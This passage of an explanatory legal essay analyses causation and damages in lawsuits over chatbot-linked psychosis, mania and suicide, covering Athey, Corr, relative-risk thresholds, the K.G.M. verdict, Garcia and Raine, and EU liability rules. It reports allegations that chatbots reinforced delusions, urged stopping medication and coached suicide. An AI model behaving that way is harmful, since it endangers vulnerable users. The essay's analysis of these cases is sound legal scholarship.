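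Psychosis after chatbot use looks more like a common allergy than like Mustapha's reaction. If roughly one user in 250 has a psychotic illness, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users include about 4.8 million people with one, and others are vulnerable without ever having been ill. That is a substantial number in the ordinary sense, and the harm is severe. The plaintiff would still have to prove that chatbots endanger these people. An allergy test can show that someone reacts to a particular ingredient, but being prone to psychosis doesn't show that a chatbot could trigger it.

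A warning may also fail to prevent the harm. People with a nut allergy can read a label and put the packet back, but someone who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and see no reason to stop. Plaintiffs may therefore prefer to argue that the design was defective because a safer one was available. The tests on real conversations would help them, since GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour less than a third as often as GPT-4o. However, a later model is only weak evidence of what the company could have built in 2024.

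### Thin skulls and crumbling skulls

A defendant must take the victim as he is, including how his condition was already likely to develop. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Thin skull & crumbling skull* describes a thin skull as a stable weakness and a crumbling skull as an unstable one whose effects the plaintiff would have experienced anyway. The defendant pays for all the harm he causes a plaintiff with a thin skull, but only for the additional harm he causes one with a crumbling skull.

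The leading case is *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), from the Supreme Court of Canada. Jon Athey, who had a weak back, was in two car accidents in February and April 1991, neither of them his fault. That autumn, a disc in his back herniated while he was stretching at a gym. The trial judge attributed 25% of the injury to the accidents and 75% to the weak back, and awarded him a quarter of his damages.

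The Supreme Court awarded Athey full damages. McInnes explains in *Causation in Tort Law* that once the accidents had materially contributed to the injury, Athey's weak back was just part of the circumstances in which the drivers had been careless. A court does not divide damages between a wrongdoer and an innocent cause. Every injury has innocent causes, just as a fire needs oxygen as well as a match, so a defendant who could deduct for them would rarely pay in full.

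The drivers also argued that Athey's back might eventually have given out without the accidents. McInnes considers this argument sound in theory, but the trial judge had found no measurable risk of that happening, so the court had no reason to reduce the damages. If there had been such a risk, the court would have reduced them according to its probability. For past facts, such as whether the accidents contributed to the herniated disc, courts instead decide which answer is more likely and then treat it as certain.

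The damages therefore depend on which of the first section's five answers applies. If the chatbot caused a new illness, the damages cover all of it. If it brought an illness forward, they cover what the person lost by falling ill early, and if it made an existing illness worse, they cover the worsening. If the chatbot only supplied the subject of the delusion, or the patient just happened to be using it, its maker owes no damages.

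### A relapse worth $71,000

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has been well for two years and has a 30% chance of relapse in the coming year. Her relapses typically last six weeks. In March, after two weeks of nightly conversations with a chatbot, she becomes manic. The chatbot encourages her to stop her medication, and the episode lasts sixteen weeks. A court finds that the chatbot was defective and that it triggered and lengthened the relapse. Each week of illness costs her $5,000 in lost pay, care and suffering, for a total of $80,000.

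Without the chatbot, she had a 30% chance of losing six weeks that year, at a cost of $30,000. The damages are

$$\$80{,}000 - 0.30 \times \$30{,}000 = \$71{,}000$$

One can check this by splitting the relapse into two parts. She recovers the full $50,000 for the ten extra weeks, because only the chatbot would have made the episode last that long, and 70% of the $30,000 for the other six weeks.

| Reasoning | Damages | Comment |
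|---|---|---|
| A healthy user would have stayed well | $0 | Breaks the eggshell skull rule |
| The chatbot was one of several causes, and a quarter responsible | $20,000 | Repeats the trial judge's mistake in *Athey* |
| Pay for the relapse, minus the 30% risk she already had | $71,000 | Follows *Athey* |
| Pay for the whole relapse | $80,000 | Ignores her existing risk |

The deduction applies even though she would probably have stayed well that year, because courts weigh hypothetical events by their probability. But the chatbot's part in the March relapse is a past fact, which courts treat as either proved or not. She gets $71,000 if the evidence makes it 51% likely that the chatbot triggered and lengthened the relapse, and nothing if it is only 49% likely.

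If doctors were sure that she would have relapsed in October anyway, she would receive $50,000 for the lengthening, plus whatever she lost by falling ill seven months early, such as wages from a job she would have kept until then. The $9,000 deduction also assumes that the March relapse replaced one she might have had later. If she is still just as likely to have another that year, she should receive the full $80,000.

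Juries seldom get such exact numbers. Instruction 3927 gives Californian jurors no formula, and the New Jersey Courts' *Aggravation of the Preexisting Disability* (1997) has different rules depending on whether the condition was causing symptoms at the time. Some rules make the defendant bear the uncertainty. An Illinois instruction for injured railway workers, reproduced by FormsWorkflow, makes the defendant liable for everything if the jury can't work out which part of the plaintiff's condition came from the aggravation. Under a rule like that, the woman would get $80,000 whenever the experts couldn't agree on how long her relapse would otherwise have lasted, which is common in psychiatry.

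### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts long treated suicide as the dead person's own act, for which no one else was responsible. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally and physically ill and killed himself eight months after the accident. The railway won because the judges held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, meaning the cause that determines legal responsibility. They reasoned that if the death could be traced back through his illness to the collision, it could also be traced back to the beginning of all causes.

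This is different from saying that the man would have died anyway. A court could accept that he would have lived if the trains had not collided, and still rule for the railway.

An early exception covered people who no longer knew what they were doing. According to the opinion in Hall Approved's *Daniels v. New York, New Haven, & Hartford Railroad*, judges agreed by 1903 that it applied to a death in an "uncontrollable frenzy", though they disagreed about other suicides. The exception was narrow, and *Tortious Inducement to Suicide* criticizes such decisions for making it almost impossible for a plaintiff to win unless the person had completely lost control of their body. It also argues that "proximate cause" was really a name for public policy.

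Hemphill (2021), in *The Suicide Rule*, calls this the traditional view, and many courts have since moved towards asking whether the suicide was foreseeable. They are also readier to impose liability on those with a duty to prevent suicide, such as psychiatric hospitals and jails. A plaintiff can still lose on foreseeability. In *Cotten v. Wilson*, a woman staying alone in a man's house shot herself with a gun he had left unsecured. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the evidence did not show her suicide to be a reasonably foreseeable probability, so her suicide broke the chain of causation.

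The House of Lords took English law further in *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008). Thomas Corr suffered a head injury at work through his employer's fault, became severely depressed and killed himself. The judges unanimously upheld his widow's claim. Depression was a foreseeable result of the accident, and suicide was not unusual enough in severe depression for the employer to call it unforeseeable. Thompsons' *Employer liable for worker’s suicide* quotes Lord Bingham's finding that the death was "not a voluntary, informed decision". The old rule existed because it seems unfair to make one person pay for another's free choice, and that reason does not apply when the defendant's wrong has damaged the victim's ability to choose.

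A family suing a chatbot company over a suicide might therefore argue that the chatbot caused or worsened an illness that took away the person's judgement, as in *Corr*. Or they might argue that the person had discussed suicide with the chatbot, which would make it hard for the company to call the death unforeseeable. If the person was already severely depressed before the first message, the company can still dispute causation.

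### Does the rule turn companies into insurers?

The simplest argument for the rule is that somebody has to bear the loss, and it is better for the wrongdoer to bear it than the victim. Without the rule, people with psychiatric illnesses would get less protection from carelessness than everyone else, even though carelessness can harm them more.

The rule also makes wrongdoers pay for roughly the harm they cause. Suppose careless driving injures 100 people, of whom 99 lose $1,000 each and one, with a fragile spine, loses $500,000, for a total of $599,000. If drivers owed each victim only what a healthy person would have lost, they would pay $100,000, about a sixth of the total, and would have too little reason to drive carefully. The rule doesn't overcharge drivers either, because one who hits an unusually sturdy person pays less than average.

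Makers of general products can object that they reach far more people than a driver does. A chatbot with a billion users will reach millions of people who are prone to psychosis. Its maker can't examine them first, and may not be able to protect them without making the chatbot colder or more evasive for everyone else, including lonely people it helps. On this view, the rule makes the company an insurer of fragile users, to the detriment of its other customers.

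But an insurer pays whenever the illness occurs. In the invented example where chatbots only attracted vulnerable people, an insurer would have paid for every first episode among heavy users, while the company would owe nothing because it caused none of them. In the example where chatbots doubled the risk for vulnerable people, the company would owe compensation for about two episodes in five, and only if the plaintiffs proved fault or a defect.

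A company's size also weakens the objection. A company with a billion users can spread the cost of injuries over all of them, which a family with a son in hospital can't do. It can also test a new version before release and look for signs of crisis afterwards, which puts it in the best position to find out which users it is hurting. The worry that chatbots would become blander is fair, but it belongs in the decision about whether the design was defective, where a court can weigh what other users would lose from the change.

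The objection is strongest where courts make mistakes about cause. About 319,000 ChatGPT users a year would have a first episode of psychosis even if the chatbot were harmless. If juries wrongly blamed it for one in a hundred of those, OpenAI would be paying for some 3,200 illnesses a year that it did not cause, as an insurer would. Narrowing the eggshell skull rule would be a poor way to prevent this, because it would also take compensation from vulnerable people whom a chatbot had harmed. Better evidence of cause would protect the company without taking compensation from those people.

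## Proving cause in court with statistical evidence

A plaintiff who blames a product for an illness usually has to prove both general causation, that the product can cause this kind of illness, and specific causation, that it did so in this person. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual that American judges consult on scientific evidence, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain that epidemiology deals with general causation. They consider it "beyond the limits of epidemiology" to decide from group studies what caused one plaintiff's illness, but note that courts have long used the studies that way.

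A plaintiff could fail to prove either that a chatbot caused his crisis or that chatbots can cause such crises at all. Even if chatbots trigger mania in some people, the man in court may already have been manic for a week when he opened the app. Or his story might be convincing, but no study can yet show that chatbots trigger mania in anyone. Lawyers who sued cigarette makers could cite the finding that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. No comparable figure exists for chatbots and psychosis.

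### But-for causes and substantial factors

Most courts decide specific causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) points out that the answer depends on a counterfactual.

Jurors in California decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Under an optional last sentence, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The test therefore usually gives the same result as the but-for test.

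The but-for test and California's test give different results when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose that a chatbot persuades a man with bipolar disorder to stop taking lithium in the same week that a newborn baby keeps him awake, and that either would have made him manic. Under the but-for test, neither caused his mania, because the other would have made him manic anyway. Under California's test, the chatbot can still be a cause. An inherited vulnerability is different, because it often needs a trigger to produce an episode. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a careless defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another condition was also a substantial factor.

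Courts disagree about whether the phrase "substantial factor" helps jurors. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on an outing with another family. The court thought that the term "proximate cause" in the older instruction could lead jurors to look for whatever happened last before the death. Jurors could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot user who stopped sleeping just before the crisis. But in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), Massachusetts's highest court called the substantial factor test "unnecessarily confusing" and returned to the but-for test.

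Under either test, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

### From a relative risk to a probability

Suppose that a good study finds a yearly risk of $R_1$ among heavy chatbot users and shows that the same people would have had a risk of $R_0$ without chatbots. Then $R_0$ out of every $R_1$ patients would have fallen ill anyway. If we know nothing else about a patient, the probability that the chatbot caused the illness is

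$$PC = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_1} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

The probability of causation passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so some American courts have treated a doubled risk as the threshold for "more likely than not". Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a defence lawyer's blog, lists decisions that discuss this threshold, several of them about silicone breast implants. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied California law to claims that Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, had caused limb defects. It held that the families needed studies showing more than a doubled risk, but accepted that other evidence about a particular child might make up for a lower figure.

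A threshold can produce very uneven results. Suppose 1,000 heavy users fall ill. If the relative risk is 1.8, chatbots caused 444 of the illnesses, but all 1,000 people would lose if statistics were their only evidence. If the relative risk is 2.2, chatbots caused 545, and all 1,000 could win.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the relative risk is biased. The survey of young Americans suggested that heavy users could show a relative risk of 1.6 even if chatbots were harmless, because people at elevated risk of psychosis use them more. The formula would then give a probability of causation of 38% when the true probability was zero. Chance adds further uncertainty. If a study finds a relative risk of 2.0 with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.7, the corresponding probability could be anywhere from 9% to 73%.

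### Why the formula can give too low a figure

In the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that the formula counts only extra cases. It misses people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner because of the exposure.

In a hypothetical large population without chatbots, 100 people would have a first episode of psychosis over the next ten years, ten in each year. Introducing chatbots brings every episode due after the first year forward by exactly twelve months.

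| | Episodes without chatbots | Episodes with chatbots | Of these, brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Each of years 2 to 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A study in year 5 would find a relative risk of 1, so the formula would give a probability of zero, even though everyone who fell ill that year lost a healthy year because of a chatbot. Over the decade, chatbots brought forward 90 of the 100 episodes but did not increase the total.

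Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risks for particular periods after first exposure. In this example, that would reveal the harm, because the relative risk in year 1 is 2. But it wouldn't help the patient from year 5, whose period shows no excess risk.

Schachtman Law concedes that such objections may be true but argues that the burden of proof remains on the plaintiff. This describes the law fairly, since a mere possibility of causation is not enough. But a plaintiff whom the product did harm can then lose because the relative risk is below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that a relative risk above 2 is necessary for proof only under restrictive biological assumptions.

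The formula also underestimates the share of crises that chatbots cause if they prevent others. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 people would have had a crisis without chatbots, and that chatbots prevent 30 of those cases but cause 50 new ones. The total is then 120, so the relative risk is 1.2 and the formula gives 17%. But chatbots caused 50 of the 120 cases, or 42%.

### The average user and the person in court

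Most people who sue will differ from the average user. Suppose chatbots have no effect on 99% of users, whose yearly risk of a first episode is 20 per 100,000. The other 1% are vulnerable, and chatbots triple their yearly risk from 1,000 to 3,000 per 100,000.

| | Vulnerable users (1%) | Other users (99%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without chatbots, per 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 29.8 |
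| Yearly risk with chatbots, per 100,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 49.8 |
| Relative risk | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Probability of causation | 67% | 0% | 40% |

Among a million users, 498 would fall ill in a year, 200 of them because of chatbots. If a court had only this average of 40%, every plaintiff would lose, including the 200 whom chatbots had harmed, because 40% is less than half. With separate figures for vulnerable users and everyone else, the 300 vulnerable patients would win, including 100 who would have fallen ill anyway, and the other 198 would rightly lose.

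In this example, a family history of schizophrenia makes it more likely that the chatbot caused the illness. A defence lawyer who brings up that history to suggest the plaintiff would have fallen ill anyway could strengthen the plaintiff's case.

But this assumes that chatbots multiply the risk. Suppose they instead add 30 cases per 100,000 in both groups. The risk among vulnerable users rises from 1,000 to 1,030, which gives a probability of only 3%. Among other users it rises from 20 to 50, which gives 60%. A claim based on statistics would then almost certainly fail if the user had a psychiatric history. The Nordic study of injuries and self-harm found a pattern between these two. The relative increase was larger among people without a diagnosis, but the absolute increase was larger among some people with one. Nobody has measured which pattern chatbots follow.

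Lawyers can also argue about which group the plaintiff belongs to. "Vulnerable users" include people who take medication and people who have stopped taking it, and the two groups may have very different risks. Schachtman Law sensibly recommends studying the relevant subgroup, but each subdivision leaves fewer patients, which makes the estimate of relative risk less certain.

### A chatbot without the defect

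The relative risks so far compare chatbot users with the same people without chatbots, but courts usually need a different comparison. In California's instruction, "conduct" means the wrongful act or omission, such as selling a chatbot with a design defect. The plaintiff therefore has to show that the harm would not have occurred with a chatbot that lacked the defect.

Suppose the yearly risk of a first episode is 20 per 100,000 without a chatbot, 30 with a well-designed one, and 60 with the defective one the company sold. Users of the defective chatbot have three times the risk of non-users, so the formula gives 67%. But they have only twice the risk they would have had with the well-designed chatbot, so on that comparison the formula gives exactly 50% and the plaintiff loses.

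Comparing versions of a chatbot is therefore often closer to the legal issue than comparing users with non-users. It could also help plaintiffs. If a well-designed chatbot would have lowered the risk to 15 by urging people to see a doctor early, the probability of causation would be 75%. In a claim about missing warnings, the comparison is with the same chatbot plus a warning, though someone becoming manic might have ignored the warning.

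### The K.G.M. verdict

The most similar case to reach a jury so far concerned social media. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that becoming addicted to them had worsened her mental health.

*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta, in its defence, blamed the plaintiff's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that her exposure to it was small, since she had watched its short videos for an average of about one minute a day.

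On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

Under California's jury instruction, a substantial factor is a cause, so Huamani and Ortutay draw a misleading contrast when they write that the plaintiff didn't have to prove that social media caused her struggles, only that it was a "substantial factor". She did not have to prove that social media was the only cause or the main one. A troubled home could have been another cause without excusing the companies. To win on this point, Meta needed the jury to believe that she would have been just as ill if Instagram had been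 designed differently.

The jury also had to separate the harm done by platform design from the harm done by the content she saw. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors were told to disregard the content. In May, Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the evidence had repeatedly tied her troubles to content and not to features such as autoplay (Jones, 2026, *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

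Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' motions on 9 June. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Meta said it expected to win on appeal, and Google said it would appeal too.

The judge ruled that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" that the design was a substantial factor, as K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). That does not mean she would have reached the same verdict. The verdict is weak evidence about social media in general and weaker evidence about chatbots, but it shows that jurors can find a technology company liable for a psychiatric injury even when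 the plaintiff had other serious troubles.

In September 2026, social media companies and teenage plaintiffs disagreed about whether jurors in upcoming trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home is a plausible cause of depression, so jurors who never hear about it could overestimate the companies' role. If they do hear about it, they could mistake one of several causes for the whole explanation.

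### Garcia and Raine

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had been instrumental in his decision to end his life. He had formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he died moments after their last exchange.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. She ruled, among other things, that product liability law could apply to Character.AI and that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused the death. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others,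 so no jury will decide it. Rinkerman cites a court filing recording an agreement in principle in one of them, *Montoya*, which concerned a girl in Colorado.

Four law professors argue in Techdirt's *Human Problems* that such claims should usually fail. They accept that a chatbot might sometimes be a but-for cause of a suicide, but think suicide has too many causes for a court to hold one company responsible. They list other risks in Sewell's life, including anxiety and depression, withdrawal from teachers and friends, severe lack of sleep, and access to a gun at home.

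The items on the list are all relevant, but they affect the case differently. If his depression began before he used the chatbot, it might have led to his death anyway. If chatting at night made him lose sleep and withdraw from friends, the chatbot could have harmed him in those ways. The gun may have been a necessary cause of his death, but another necessary cause doesn't excuse a defendant. The professors' broader argument is about how far legal responsibility should reach, and the number of causes doesn't settle that, since most deaths have several.

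In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's case summary, *Artificial Intelligence*.

In its answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company says Raine told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. It also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

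The first point, his recurring suicidal thoughts, is mainly about cause. They made his risk higher than average even without ChatGPT, but most teenagers who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, so his history doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The second point, the hundred messages urging him to get help, is more relevant to whether the design was defective. Those messages would be strong evidence of a careful design if ChatGPT's other replies were harmless, but much weaker evidence if some of those replies encouraged him. Jurors would need the whole log to judge this, and OpenAI itself relies on what it calls a "full reading" of the chat history.

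### The lawsuits of 2026

In February 2026, a California court brought *Raine* and 11 other cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco, under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. A court can do this when cases share legal and factual issues, but each plaintiff must still prove specific causation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

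Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a later complaint, filed in July by a man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that when he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He says he was already delusional, so his claim is mainly that ChatGPT made his illness worse. He does not need to prove that it gave him bipolar disorder or started the episode.

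In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT resulted in "AI-induced psychosis". Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, much like Ms. A, the patient at UCSF. The term "AI-induced" presupposes that ChatGPT caused the psychosis. Hill and Works still have to prove this, and doctors have no test for it.

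A third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no cause in his family or emotional life. A clean history makes it unlikely that a particular boy would have died in those months without a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused his death, because the probability of causation depends on how much the chatbot raised the risk. If the risk for boys like him was one in a million with or without ChatGPT, his death would still have been extremely unlikely, but the probability that ChatGPT caused it would be zero.

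State governments may be able to avoid much of this difficulty. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. States can often win a deception case without proving that the product made any particular person ill, so a victory would reveal little about how many crises ChatGPT had caused.

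As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis, mania or suicide, and no such case appears to have gone to a jury.

### How experts might fill the gap

Without an estimate of relative risk for chatbots, plaintiffs will probably rely on psychiatrists who list the possible causes of a crisis and rule out as many as they can. California's courts allow this kind of testimony within limits.

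In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015), a man blamed the diabetes drug Actos for his bladder cancer. The trial judge threw out his expert's testimony because the expert had not ruled out every other possible cause. According to Justia, an appeals court restored the jury's verdict because there was no substantial evidence that the other causes were relevant to him.

A woman who blamed talcum powder for her ovarian cancer won at trial, but the judge overturned the verdict. Boranian (2017), writing on a blog for drug companies' lawyers, reports that the judge found the evidence of specific causation too weak. An appeals court later disagreed in part but upheld the order for a new trial.

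*Cooper* will only partly help chatbot plaintiffs. An expert can ignore a cause that nothing in the record suggests, but many psychiatric records suggest several. Ms. A's doctors would have to account for her lost sleep and the stimulant she took. The talc and Actos experts could also start from studies of those products. But a psychiatrist who rules out drugs, fever and sleeplessness has not shown that a chatbot is a possible cause.

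### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union is about to make some of this easier for injured people. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring proof that they were careless.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the company's servers. It does not count information as a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's replies are information, like the text of an e-book. A plaintiff could answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the replies.

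The damage it covers includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A diagnosed psychosis or manic episode should qualify, but ordinary distress after a conversation would not.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but if they prove that a product was defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect", the court must presume that the defect caused it. This could help someone who relapsed after a chatbot advised them to stop taking medication. It is less clear that psychosis is typical of excessive flattery by a chatbot, because the evidence needed to show this doesn't exist yet.

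Another presumption applies where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives two examples that fit chatbots well. One is proving a link between a medicine and the onset of a health condition, and the other is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. National courts will have to decide how likely the defect or causal link must be.

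Companies can rebut either presumption, for instance with a good study showing no excess risk. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, companies may also have to disclose evidence, which could include their safety tests as well as the chat logs. If they refuse, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The directive will not help people whose crises involved only chatbots already on the market. But substantially modifying a product, including through a software update, counts as putting a new product on the market. A major new model would probably qualify, though courts may disagree about smaller changes.

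### What a chat log can prove

A complete log shows facts about one user that no population study can establish, including when heavy use began, what the user had already told the chatbot about their health, and who first brought up an idea. It can also show that the chatbot gave particular advice and that the user reported following it.

Logs are most useful when medicine already explains the rest of the story. Suppose that a chatbot tells a woman with bipolar disorder to stop her medication, she stops, and she becomes manic. If stopping raises her risk of relapse that month from 2% to 8%, the relative risk is 4, and the probability that stopping caused the relapse is 75%. If there is an 80% chance that she would have kept taking the medication without the chatbot's advice, the probability that the chatbot caused the relapse is

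$$0.75 \times 0.80 = 60\%$$

She could therefore win without any study of chatbots and psychosis. If there were only a 60% chance that she would have kept taking it, the result would be 45%, and the company would have good reason to ask whether she had stopped taking it before.

This reasoning is weaker when a chatbot only agreed with a delusion. Jurors can see the agreement in the log, but they can't tell from it whether the user would have become just as ill without that agreement. They would need to know how often people fall ill anyway, which only population studies can measure.

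The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. In the earlier example, 49.8 of every 100,000 users fell ill, and chatbots caused 20 of those illnesses, or 40%. Suppose the chatbot introduced the main delusional idea in half of those 20 cases, but in only a fifth of the other 29.8. Logs would show the chatbot introducing the idea in about 10 cases it had caused and 6 it had not. For a plaintiff with such a log, the probability that the chatbot caused the illness would rise from 40% to 63%.

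Nobody knows the real percentages. Plaintiffs' lawyers will choose the most disturbing passages, and jurors who have never read the logs of people who stayed well can't tell how unusual those passages are. If chatbots caused none of the 49.8 illnesses, the probability that the chatbot caused the plaintiff's illness would be zero, even if it had introduced every idea in the log.
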